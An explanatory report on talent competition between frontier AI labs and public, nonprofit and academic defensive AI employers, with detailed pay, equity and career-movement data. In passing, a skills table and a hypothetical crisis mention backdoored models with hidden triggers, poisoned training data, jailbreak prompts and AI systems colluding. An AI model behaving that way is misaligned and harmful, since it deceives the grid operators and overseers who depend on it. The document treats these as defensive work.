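# Talent competition between frontier AI labs and defensive AI work

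## What is defensive AI work, and who competes to hire for it?

Defensive AI work means building or testing AI tools meant to protect people, chiefly in cyber defence, biosecurity (protection against dangerous germs and toxins, natural or engineered) and the evaluation of AI systems. It requires people skilled in machine learning, or people who know security or biology and enough machine learning to build such tools. The companies that train the most capable AI models want many of the same people. Government agencies, nonprofits and universities compete with these companies for staff but offer lower pay and usually less computing power. A common worry in AI policy is that the companies will hire so many specialists that too few remain to build protective tools independently of them.

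### General models, narrow systems and defensive tools

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta or xAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, defines general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks. A chatbot that summarises contracts, writes code and answers chemistry questions fits this definition. A narrow system does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Self-driving cars are also narrow, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

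How capable a model must be to count as "frontier" is less settled. Bengio and colleagues give no numerical threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a threshold by size, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. A "large frontier developer" must also have annual revenue above $500 million. Few companies qualify under either usage, because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by Bengio and colleagues' estimate. Few other employers can offer a specialist the chance to train one.

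Bengio and colleagues also define defensive technologies as those that reduce the risks of another technology without modifying it. By that definition, a tool that detects nerve agent ingredients in a shipping order is defensive, but training a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve agents is a safeguard instead. Evaluation fits the definition awkwardly, since a test reduces no risk until somebody acts on the result. It still belongs with defensive AI work because it uses the same specialists and much of the same public money.

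Each of the three fields has a product that shows what the work looks like.

In biosecurity, defensive AI work includes work on screening software. Companies that make DNA to order use this software to block orders for the genetic material of harmful pathogens such as smallpox. The software needs upkeep. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) cites research in which AI-assisted protein design got harmful sequences past it.

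Inspect, a set of open-source tools for testing AI models, is an example of defensive work in AI evaluation. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, publishes it so that outside researchers can run and extend the tests.

The typical cyber defence product is an AI tool that searches software for flaws so the owner can fix them before an attacker finds them. The British government plans to run such tools across the country's critical infrastructure from a new £70 million vulnerability centre, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

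Building these products takes different skills and resources. A small team with strong biology skills can improve DNA screening because the task is narrow. Inspect is software for testing other people's models. A flaw-finding tool is often built on a general model, so its builders may never train a model themselves but still depend on a frontier lab or a developer that publishes its models for download.

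### The employers

Investors, parent companies and paying customers fund the frontier labs. The labs can offer very high pay, much of it in company shares, along with a lot of computing power and daily work on unreleased models. They also employ many people who do defensive work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that hundreds of researchers at the frontier labs work directly on alignment (making models behave as intended), safety and security. A specialist who joins a lab may therefore still be doing defensive work.

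Taxpayers fund the government employers, whose budgets vary a good deal. The US centre for testing advanced AI is CAISSI, part of the standards agency NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was called CAISI until autumn 2026. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News’ *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, puts its 2026 financial year budget at about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. It estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan assigns to it.

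UK AISI reports having £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing capacity. In October 2026 the British government promised it a further £120 million. This was part of an AI security package that techUK, the technology industry's trade association, puts at more than £415 million in *Budget Bytes* (2026).

Government security agencies recruit from the same pool. In the United States, they include CISA, the main civilian cyber defence agency, and the National Security Agency, which protects sensitive government networks and breaks into foreign ones. Governments can offer mainly non-financial benefits: access to classified information, legal authority, a public mission, and, at UK AISI, the chance to test leading models before release.

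The European Union buys some of its expertise from outside. The European AI Office is the European Commission's unit for AI rules, and METR, an American nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, has a contract to advise it on assessing the risk that humans lose control of an AI system.

That contract supplies a small part of METR's income. The rest comes from foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, from individual donors and from UK AISI. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier lab employees, though it uses a significant amount of free model access. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million raised in six months, nearly five times CAISI's funding for a year, though donors may spread them over several years. Philanthropy on this scale is new. *Funders*, the donor list of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that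 studies trends in AI, shows a single grant of $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026; the same funder's largest grant in 2025 was $8.5 million. Nonprofits offer independence, a public-interest purpose and the freedom to work on problems with little commercial value.

University groups get their money from research grants and teaching income. Some of the grants come from the government institutes, including UK AISI, which has more than £15 million to give to outside teams. Universities can offer freedom to choose problems, time for theory, and students. Their researchers also hold no lab shares that would create a conflict of interest if they later took a government post.

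Federally funded research centres such as MITRE, RAND and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory are American organisations that sit between government and the private sector. They work mainly for federal sponsors, and many of their staff already hold security clearances.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also to supply Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in model credits. The public lab may therefore compete with these companies for biologists while using their models in its experiments.

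### The scarce skills

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the fullest list of the skills needed for defensive AI work. It identifies the people the US government would have to call up within days or weeks if AI played a decisive part in a national emergency, and sorts them into eight categories.

| Category | What the specialist does |
|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Works out how models function inside and develops ways to control them |
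| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Designs capability tests, attacks models to expose weaknesses, traces a harmful output to its cause |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Detects and stops collusion or runaway feedback among several AI systems |
| Engineering, hardware implementation and monitoring | Watches running models and their use of computing power, rolls them back or shuts them down |
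| Adversarial defence | Removes hidden triggers and poisoned training data, protects a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) from theft |
| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | Blocks prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, secures the interfaces through which customers reach it |
| Data integrity and forensics | Finds contaminated or sensitive training data and traces where it came from |
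| Systems safety and risk governance | Checks a model's security against official standards, writes the formal case that a system is safe |

The detailed version in the appendix adds a ninth, security engineering, which includes hardening data centres and controlling who can access the model weights.

Most of these people work outside government. The private sector has the highest concentration, and teams at the frontier labs often cover the full range of the table. Large technology and security companies such as Microsoft and CrowdStrike employ many more, with a higher share of US citizens than the labs have. Universities are strong on theory, but their experts are scattered and less used to urgent operational work. The nonprofits are small and specialised. A few independent researchers, some with no more than a bachelor's degree, do useful work, but standard government hiring filters can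 miss them. Inside government, the Institute found capable but small teams, including at CAISI, the national laboratories and the defence research agency DARPA.

This map is based on interviews and public information, and the Institute calls the part outside government a best guess because companies seldom disclose who works on what. The map covers only US citizens, because only they can get the clearances needed for classified work. Most people with AI doctorates in the United States were born abroad, so the map leaves out a large part of the American AI workforce, as well as everyone in Britain and the EU.

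The competition is so direct because almost everything in the table is ordinary work at a frontier lab. Someone who designs capability tests at OpenAI could do the same at UK AISI within days. According to the Institute for Progress, evaluators at CAISI have to try many setups until a model shows its full ability, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it solved the problem or guessed. Lab evaluators do that too. Skill at finding software flaws transfers just as well, since probing a model's hacking ability for a lab and looking for holes in a hospital's network draw on much the same craft.

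Other skills do not carry over. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's table includes no virologists and no engineers who understand industrial control systems, the computers that run power grids and waterworks. The Institute assumes that these people will come from elsewhere and work alongside the AI specialists. In one of its hypothetical crises, grid operators notice that their AI monitor has stopped flagging one kind of probe against the control systems. The AI specialists can search the model for a hidden trigger, but the team needs the operators to recognize that something is wrong with the grid.

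Testing AI models also requires experts from outside machine learning. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a test built with CAISSI to help agencies judge the risk that AI models pose in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). People with machine learning skills can run such a test, but chemists are needed to write and grade the questions. The Institute for Progress expects CAISSI to develop its tests on chemical and biological weapons with departments that already employ the experts.

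Officials and practitioners told the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that world-class expertise in both AI and a second relevant field is exceedingly rare. They said that a team of single-field experts takes longer to learn each other's terminology than most crises last. They also said that the US government has plenty of cyber experts but few who also understand AI, and that it is losing people who combine AI with biology. These claims come from interviews and are not backed by headcounts. Labs also compete for biologists, whom they need to test whether models could help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule this out.

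### The claim under test

According to the argument that lab hiring weakens society's defences, gaps in pay and prestige draw specialists to the frontier labs, which leaves fewer for independent defensive work. As a result, some protective tools arrive late, some come only from the labs, and some never get built. Each step needs its own evidence, because one could be true while the next is false.

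Most specialists work in the private sector, but this does not show that pay or prestige drew them there. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy did not study the causes, and calls it only "reasonable to assume" that they include pay, along with faster decisions, freedom in research and the wish to work on the newest models. If access to frontier models is the main attraction, a government that doubles its salaries will still lose most of the candidates it wants. Surveys of people who chose between offers would help settle the question, as would records of what happened to recruitment after an agency raised its pay.

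The claim that lab hiring causes a shortage elsewhere assumes that newcomers don't replace the people labs hire. The same Institute notes that large numbers of newcomers enter the field each year. But one employer, Elizabeth Barnes, names hiring as the main limit on METR's research in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. She describes fundraising as a partial limit on hiring, "especially given the skyrocketing comp that AI companies are offering". Barnes was appealing for donations at the time. The post probably predates the $71 million, since it describes an older donation policy. Whether METR filled vacancies faster after the money came in would be a better measure than Barnes's complaint.

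The last step in the argument, that missing specialists lead to missing tools, has rival explanations. One is budget. An agency with no money for a post cannot lose the candidate to Anthropic, and CAISSI has less than a fifth of the funding the Institute for Progress thinks it needs. Another is access. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic released in spring 2026, can carry out large cyberattacks with little human help. CISA still could not use it weeks after the release, according to the Institute for Progress, and hiring more people would not by itself have given the agency access. Showing that the talent gap caused a delay would require identifying the tool, the date by which people needed it, and the post that stayed empty in the meantime.

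## How large are the pay gaps?

The gap in cash pay between the frontier labs and the organisations that compete with them for staff is large but fairly easy to measure. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) compares base pay for senior technical roles. The best-paid staff earn about $109,000 a year at the EU AI Office, $175,000 at UK AISI, $340,000 at METR and $422,000 in the labs' European offices. These figures exclude equity, which can be worth more than the salary. Equity makes the gap several times wider and much harder to measure, because the value of a share grant depends on when someone joined, how long they stay and the share price once they can sell.

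### How a lab pays its staff

A lab employee's total compensation consists of a salary, equity, and sometimes a cash bonus, which employers pay either once for joining or yearly for results. Government agencies, universities and charities cannot offer equity because they have no shares.

Labs mostly grant equity in two forms. A stock option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a price set on the day of the grant, called the exercise price. If the share price rises, the employee can still buy at the exercise price and keep the difference. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of a share once certain conditions are met, and the employee pays nothing for it.

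The difference between options and RSUs matters most when a share price falls. The options that Anthropic gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in June 2025 had an exercise price of $2.38, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Suppose an engineer received 10,000 options on those terms and 10,000 RSUs. At $83 a share, the options are worth 10,000 × ($83 − $2.38), or $806,200, and the RSUs are worth $830,000. If the price drops to $2, the options are worthless but the RSUs are still worth $20,000.

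Employees gain ownership of a grant over time, as it vests. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options in 2024 on a schedule common among start-ups: a quarter vested after one year and the rest vest monthly over the next three. Someone on this schedule who leaves after eleven months gets nothing from the grant, and someone who leaves after two years keeps half.

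Most of Anthropic's RSUs also vest over four years, but holders received no shares until the registration statement for the company's stock market listing took effect, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains. Private companies often add this second condition because US income tax is due when employees receive the shares, and those who cannot sell any may not have the cash to pay it.

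Before a company goes public, staff can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges it. In April 2026, selected Anthropic shareholders, including current and former employees, sold almost 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for about $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Seven months later, Anthropic (2026) priced its public offering at $83 a share. The April sellers had given up about $57 a share, but they had received cash for shares whose future value was uncertain.

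Employees cannot sell all their shares as soon as their company lists, either. Anthropic's staff, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, so an employee with $1 million of shares that morning could have turned at most about $100,000 of them into cash that day, before tax. These staff can sell up to another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after that, most of them must sell through written trading plans that set the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. Many must wait 60 days between making the plan and the first sale.

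### What Anthropic's accounts show

Google and Meta report staff costs for the whole company, so their accounts do not show what their AI researchers earn. OpenAI does not publish accounts. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 2026 is much more informative, because the company does little except build and sell AI models. Annual figures in a US prospectus must be audited, but half-year figures usually are not.

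Anthropic recorded $1.2 billion in stock-based compensation expense for 2025. The expense for the first half of 2026 was $2.2 billion, up from $286 million in the first half of 2025. Headcount also grew, from about 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that headcount rose by about 170% in the year to September 2026, which implies roughly 1,960 employees in September 2025.

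Dividing the 2025 equity expense by 1,960 people gives a rough estimate of $610,000 each, while dividing it by the 940 who were there at the start of the year gives almost $1.3 million. The true average is probably nearer the lower figure, since most of the expense fell in the second half of the year, when the staff was larger. For the first half of 2026, a headcount of 3,600 (midway between the two September figures) gives about $600,000 per person in six months. The same method gives about $200,000 for the first half of 2025. The equity cost per employee seems to have tripled in a year, so Elizabeth Barnes's complaint about skyrocketing pay at AI companies fits at least this one lab.

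Even these figures are too low, because they leave out the RSUs. Accounting rules let a company delay recording an award's expense until its conditions look likely to be met, and Anthropic had recorded no RSU expense before the listing. NDTV Profit reports that the company would have recorded $2.9 billion at once if the listing had happened on 30 June 2026. It expects to record another $23.7 billion for the RSUs over a weighted average of about 2.1 years. That is roughly $11 billion a year, or about $2 million a year for each of the 5,300 employees. This estimate is crude, because some people will leave before their shares vest and Anthropic has kept making new grants since June.

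The expense also differs from what the employee ends up with. A company values an award on the day of the grant and spreads that value over the vesting period, so a later rise in the share price is never recorded as pay. Amodei's June 2025 RSUs appeared in the prospectus at $9.26 million, but they were worth about $30.3 million by the end of that year and about $142 million at the listing price.

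Rao's pay shows how far the two measures can differ. His reported compensation from Anthropic for 2025 was $720,250, almost all of it salary, because he received no new equity that year. But at the end of 2025 he held 5.76 million options from an old grant, which he could already exercise at $1.30 when shares were worth $17.66. His paper gain on them was about $94 million.

A specialist choosing today between Anthropic and UK AISI would get a grant at today's share price, so its value on the day of the grant is the right figure to compare with a salary. Gains in the share price since the grant matter more for someone who already works at the lab and would lose unvested shares by leaving. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports that Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, said Anthropic had lost very few staff and that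 people understood what they would give up. Benson's business is trading such shares, and he gave no departure rate. Still, a government that wants to hire a mid-career lab researcher may have to compete with several years of accumulated gains as well as next year's pay.

### Why the averages mislead

When Anthropic listed, headlines put the average employee's stake at about $44 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, divides an estimated $232 billion in employee holdings by 5,300 people to get this figure. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91 and a little over 1.1 billion other awards. At $83 a share, the options are worth about $144 billion and the other awards about $91 billion, for a total close to Fore's estimate.

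The average overstates what a typical employee holds. Hill estimates that about 600 employees have stakes above $100 million, up to 2,800 have more than $10 million and about 5,100 have more than $1 million. If that is right, the median employee holds roughly $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. The top 600 together hold at least $60 billion, and probably much more.

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, has a lower estimate of about 2,800 current and former employees with at least $1 million. The difference is partly because Sacra counts only vested equity, before tax, and assumes a lower valuation for the company. Both estimates come from models because the prospectus gives totals, not individual holdings. Reuters, whose report The Business Times carried, could not verify either estimate.

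Most of the spread in pay comes from when people joined. The share price rose so fast that joining a few months earlier could raise someone's pay more than a promotion.

| Date | Share value | What the figure is | Value at $83 of shares worth $100,000 on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $5.39 | Accounting value of Amodei's new RSUs | $1,540,000 |
| End of 2025 | $17.66 | Value of unvested awards at year end | $470,000 |
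| April 2026 | $25.91 | Price in the employee share sale | $320,000 |
| 30 September 2026 | about $69 | Implied by $119 billion of paper gains on options | $120,000 |
| 18 November 2026 | $83.00 | Listing price | $100,000 |
| 19 November 2026 | $97.17 | Close of the first trading day | $85,000 |

A $1 million grant accepted in June 2025 would have been worth about $15 million at the listing, compared with about $1.2 million for the same grant accepted in September 2026. Earlier hires did even better. According to The Business Times, the Anthropic options outstanding at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents. Benson expects people who joined early in very junior roles to end up richer than people who joined in very senior roles just before the listing.

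Anthropic's windfall is also unusually broad. IBTimes UK, citing CNN, reports that SpaceX's listing in June 2026 made about 4,400 of its 22,000 employees millionaires on paper. That is 20%, compared with Hill's estimate of 96% at Anthropic. Anthropic's windfall is therefore a poor guide to what a new recruit at another lab will earn.

Employees also cannot count on getting the prices in the table. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $97.17, a fall of 13%. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) puts the day's peak at 39% above the listing price. Most staff could not sell most of their holdings at any of these prices, and those with options also had to pay the exercise price and tax.

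### Other labs and the largest offers

The best-known figure for OpenAI is an average of about $1.5 million in stock per employee in 2025, which the Wall Street Journal reported from financial information the company had given to investors. OpenAI has not published audited accounts that would confirm it. The figure is higher than the $610,000 to $1.3 million that Anthropic's 2025 accounts imply, but Anthropic's figure leaves out RSUs, so the actual gap may have been smaller. Both averages are a poor guide to an ordinary engineer's pay if a few large awards make up much of the total.

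The largest individual offers are known only from press reports and rivals' statements. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had received offers that large and that the money was not simply a signing bonus. The New York Times later reported that Meta had agreed to pay a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. Altman had a reason to make a competitor's tactics look extravagant, and neither company published a contract.

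Offers like these affect a few dozen people at most, as far as anyone has reported. They probably matter less to UK AISI or CISA than the ordinary pay package for an experienced engineer, because a public employer couldn't match an offer of $10 million any more than one of $250 million. They do raise the averages, and they may change what other researchers think their own work is worth.

### Public agencies, nonprofits and universities

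Gardhouse and colleagues give the most useful comparison of base pay in Europe. They took the EU figures from the European Commission's official salary grades and the UK figures from civil service pay bands and UK AISI's job pages. For the labs, they used pay reports on Glassdoor and Levels.fyi, filtered for the European offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, mostly in London, Dublin and Munich. They converted all figures to US dollars.

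| Employer | Senior technical roles | Policy and legal roles |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000 to $175,000 | Policy $49,000 to $74,000; legal $58,000 to $101,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 | not included |
| Labs' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some roles above $724,000 | about $199,000 to $290,000 |

The two public rows come from official scales, so they reliably show what the employer can pay, but not where on the scale most staff sit. The lab row is less reliable because it comes from people who chose to post their pay on a website, and nobody knows how typical they are. The ranges may also cover different levels of seniority. A specialist who starts at $52,000 in Brussels is probably more junior than one who starts at $241,000 in London. Comparing the top of each range reduces this problem but does not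 remove it.

The table probably understates the pay gap between METR and the labs. METR hires mainly in Berkeley, California, so its main competitors for staff are the labs' headquarters across the bay in San Francisco. The table covers only the labs' European offices, and salaries for AI engineers are generally higher in California.

Salary figures overstate the gap for EU staff. They pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax on their salaries, and most people who move to Brussels from another country receive an expatriation allowance of 16% on top of basic pay. A specialist on $109,000 there keeps more of it than one on the same salary at a London company. British civil servants receive government pension contributions worth more than a quarter of their basic salary. These extras narrow the gap but come nowhere near closing it.

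No American agency appears in this comparison. Most white-collar federal employees, including many at CISA, are paid on the General Schedule, which had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025 even in the most expensive cities. NIST, the parent agency of CAISSI, has its own pay bands with the same ceiling. Special pay rules allow higher salaries for some posts. US Tech Force, a federal programme that began recruiting technologists for two-year placements in December 2025, advertised salaries of about $150,000 to $200,000.

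So the maximum ordinary federal pay for a specialist is slightly higher than UK AISI's and well below METR's. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports that in May 2024 Anthropic offered $140,000 to $190,000 plus equity for an administrative business partner, whose job involved managing calendars for the company's leaders. The top of that range was about $5,000 below the 2025 federal ceiling but above the most that UK AISI pays a senior technical specialist.

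Universities pay junior researchers least of all. The US National Institutes of Health set its starting stipend for postdoctoral researchers at $62,232 for the 2025 financial year, and many American universities follow its rates in biology. Professors earn far more, and many can add summer pay from grants and consulting fees, including from AI companies. But a biologist who has just finished a five-year doctorate and knows enough machine learning to work on DNA screening would start at about a quarter of the lowest technical salary in the labs' European offices.

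Biosecurity nonprofits recruit many of their scientists from universities, where postdoc pay is low, so an offer that looks small next to an AI lab's may still be a large raise. They compete directly with AI labs mainly when hiring people who know both biology and machine learning.

### Four years at each employer

Because equity often vests over four years, a four-year total is the natural way to compare a lab job with a public one. For a specialist at the top of each technical range in the comparison by Gardhouse and colleagues, four years of base pay comes to $436,000 at the EU AI Office, $700,000 at UK AISI, $1.36 million at METR and about $1.69 million in a lab's European office. A US federal employee at the 2025 ceiling would earn about $781,000. These totals are before tax and exclude raises, bonuses and pensions.

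Assume the lab also grants the specialist shares worth $2.4 million on the joining date, vesting evenly at $600,000 a year. The yearly amount is close to the lower estimate of Anthropic's 2025 stock expense per employee, which left out RSUs. It was not measured at these offices, and European staff may well receive smaller grants than staff in San Francisco.

The specialist should not count the grant at full value. The shares might fall, they might be hard to sell for years, and the specialist might leave or lose the job before they vest. Anyone who holds most of their wealth in one employer's shares also carries a risk that an outside investor could spread. If *d* is the fraction by which the specialist marks down the grant for these reasons, the package is worth

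four years' salary + (1 − *d*) × grant.

With *d* at one half, the lab package comes to $1.69 million + $1.2 million, or $2.89 million. There is no agreed value for *d*, so the table also gives the result if the grant is worthless, if it counts at full value, and if the shares triple before the specialist sells.

| Lab package over four years | Total | Multiple of EU AI Office | Multiple of UK AISI | Multiple of METR |
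|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary only, shares worthless | $1.69 million | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Shares marked down by half | $2.89 million | 6.6 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Shares at full grant value | $4.09 million | 9.4 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| Shares triple | $8.89 million | 20.4 | 12.7 | 6.5 |

The last row is plausible, since Anthropic's shares more than tripled between the employee sale in April 2026 and the listing in November. The first row is also possible, since share prices in a young industry can collapse. Even in the first row, the specialist earns almost four times as much at the lab as at the EU AI Office and 2.4 times as much as at UK AISI, so the lab pays more than either government body whatever happens to the shares. But someone who leaves the lab after eleven months, before any equity vests on a schedule like Rao's, would be only about $75,000 ahead of a colleague at METR.

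The result is sensitive to the size of the grant. At OpenAI's reported average of $1.5 million a year, the grant would be $6 million over four years. Even after marking the grant down by half, the package would total about $4.7 million, nearly seven times UK AISI's total and about 3.4 times METR's. At the salaries in this example, a lab offering half that grant, with the same markdown, would still offer more than twice as much as METR.

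Raising the pay of 100 of UK AISI's technical staff from the top of its range to the top of the labs' European range would cost $247,000 more per person each year, or about $25 million in total. That is more than a quarter of UK AISI's annual funding of £66 million (roughly $88 million). It would be painful, though a government could choose to pay it. Matching an equity grant of $600,000 a year in cash would add another $60 million, bringing the total to about $85 million, almost the whole budget. The US is in a worse position, since CAISI's $10 million a year would not cover the stock of seven employees at OpenAI's reported average.

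Among the employers compared, METR comes closest to the labs' pay. Its salary range is the only one that overlaps with theirs, and its best-paid technical staff earn $99,000 more in base salary than the lowest-paid senior technical staff in the labs' European offices. UK AISI comes next, but its top rate is $66,000 below the labs' lowest. The EU AI Office is furthest behind, with a top rate $17,000 below UK AISI's lowest. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the AI Office does not reach even basic parity with other public bodies doing similar work.

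That ranking does not hold for every job. UK AISI pays its technical specialists far more than its policy staff, who earn at most $74,000, while the EU AI Office has the same range for both. A policy specialist could therefore earn more at the EU AI Office than at UK AISI. The top of the labs' European range for policy specialists is nearly four times the top of UK AISI's. For lawyers, the two public bodies pay similar amounts, $109,000 and $101,000, while the labs pay up to about $290,000.

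## Why do specialists choose frontier labs?

A job at a frontier lab combines pay, access to computing power and unreleased models, and a well-known name, so it is hard to tell which of them attracted a specialist. No large survey of people who held competing offers seems to exist. Most of what researchers know comes from records of who changed jobs and when, and from experiments in which other employers varied the pay they advertised.

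### From universities to industry

The best-measured movement of specialists is from universities to companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, uses a survey of computing departments to show where new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada find work.

| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
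| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 2 | 69% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

Between 2022 and 2024, the number joining companies rose by only eight, while the number taking academic jobs almost doubled. Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. That seems fair for new graduates, at least up to 2024. But many first academic jobs are postdoctoral posts that last only a few years, after which people can join a frontier lab. "Industry" also covers every kind of company, so the 288 may include people who went to banks and carmakers as well as OpenAI.

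AI researchers at universities have become more likely to leave for industry. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked published papers to US Census Bureau job and earnings records for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4%. Over five years, 100 academics would lose about 11 people at the lower rate and about 16 at the higher rate. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

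These records end in 2021 and the PhD counts end in 2024, so neither covers the period when Anthropic's equity cost per employee tripled. They also cover only North America, and comparable figures for Britain and the EU are harder to find.

AI researchers who leave academia for industry tend to be young and successful. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, followed 60,701 AI researchers and found that 8% had moved to industry. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025) found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* reports that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

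That ratio compares two extremes. Since nobody can have more than a 100% chance of moving, the average veteran's chance must have been at most 1% a year. So the ratio could be very large even if most of the young stars stayed. It does suggest that companies are selective, and that universities lose people who are still building a reputation.

When professors leave, universities also lose teachers. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, counted 211 full or partial departures of AI faculty from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. In 149 cases the professor took an industry job, and in 62 they founded a start-up. Gofman and Jin then looked at 504 graduates of 84 universities who had founded AI companies. When a university lost one standard deviation more tenured AI professors, nearly 5% fewer of the students who graduated four to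 six years later founded AI companies. The companies that students did found raised about 20% less early funding, or $1.66 million less on average.

Gofman and Jin tested several rival explanations. An economic slump in the university's city can't explain much, because 87% of the founders set up somewhere else, and the effect was stronger for them than for those who stayed. A general decline of the university should also have reduced the number of ordinary software start-ups, but there was no such reduction. Professors' departures in the three years before graduation had no significant effect. The effect came mainly from professors who left before the students arrived, which fits the idea that students lost out on their teaching.

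The study is observational, so an unmeasured cause could explain its results. It also counts start-ups, and a graduate who never founds a company may still become a good evaluator at CAISSI. But it raises the possibility that hiring a professor away from a university reduces the supply of specialists several years later, an effect that a count of departing professors would not include.

The supply of specialists may also be shrinking because fewer students are studying computer science. Stanford HAI reports that the number of computer science majors at US four-year universities fell by 11% between 2024 and 2025. National Student Clearinghouse figures released in October 2026 show a further fall of more than 12% in undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science. Graduate programmes in the field lost 27% of their students in two years. That decline will affect employers sooner,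 because most of the missing undergraduates would not have finished a doctorate until the 2030s.

The decline may not reach AI specialists. The number of master's graduates in AI software fields rose by 17% between 2023 and 2024, although those students enrolled before the decline. If the number of specialists falls, the employers that pay least will probably be the first to have trouble hiring.

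### Computing power, models and colleagues

Akcigit and colleagues' records are some evidence that computing power matters apart from pay. Top industry salaries began to climb in the early 2010s, around the time the neural network AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Young academics' moves to large, established companies sped up later, after Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves with more data and computing power than most universities can afford.

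After 2017, the yearly rate at which AI academics under 40 moved to companies more than 20 years old with over 1,000 employees rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. The rate at which they moved to all other companies stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues attribute the difference to the data and hardware that the large companies owned.

That interpretation has problems. Google was founded in 1998 and passed the 20-year mark in 2018, so part of the jump may just be Google changing category. OpenAI, founded in 2015, belongs to the group that did not grow. Large companies were also raising pay in the same years, so a researcher who joined one in 2018 got more money as well as more computing power.

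Computing power also matters less for some kinds of work. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, about 71% of them in academia, about research with human participants. They mainly lacked time, funding and access to participants. Someone who studies how people respond to a manipulative chatbot needs volunteers more than a data centre, so a lab's hardware attracts them less than it attracts someone who wants to train models.

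*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities should stop trying to compete at the technological frontier and instead judge the quality of research, check whether others can reproduce it, and act as a counterweight to private interests. This role overlaps with evaluation in defensive AI work, but a university group can't check a model it can't use, so the proposal depends on access to the models.

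Access to frontier models may get worse for people outside the labs. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether labs would release models that can speed up AI research. Half of those 20 expected labs to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release.

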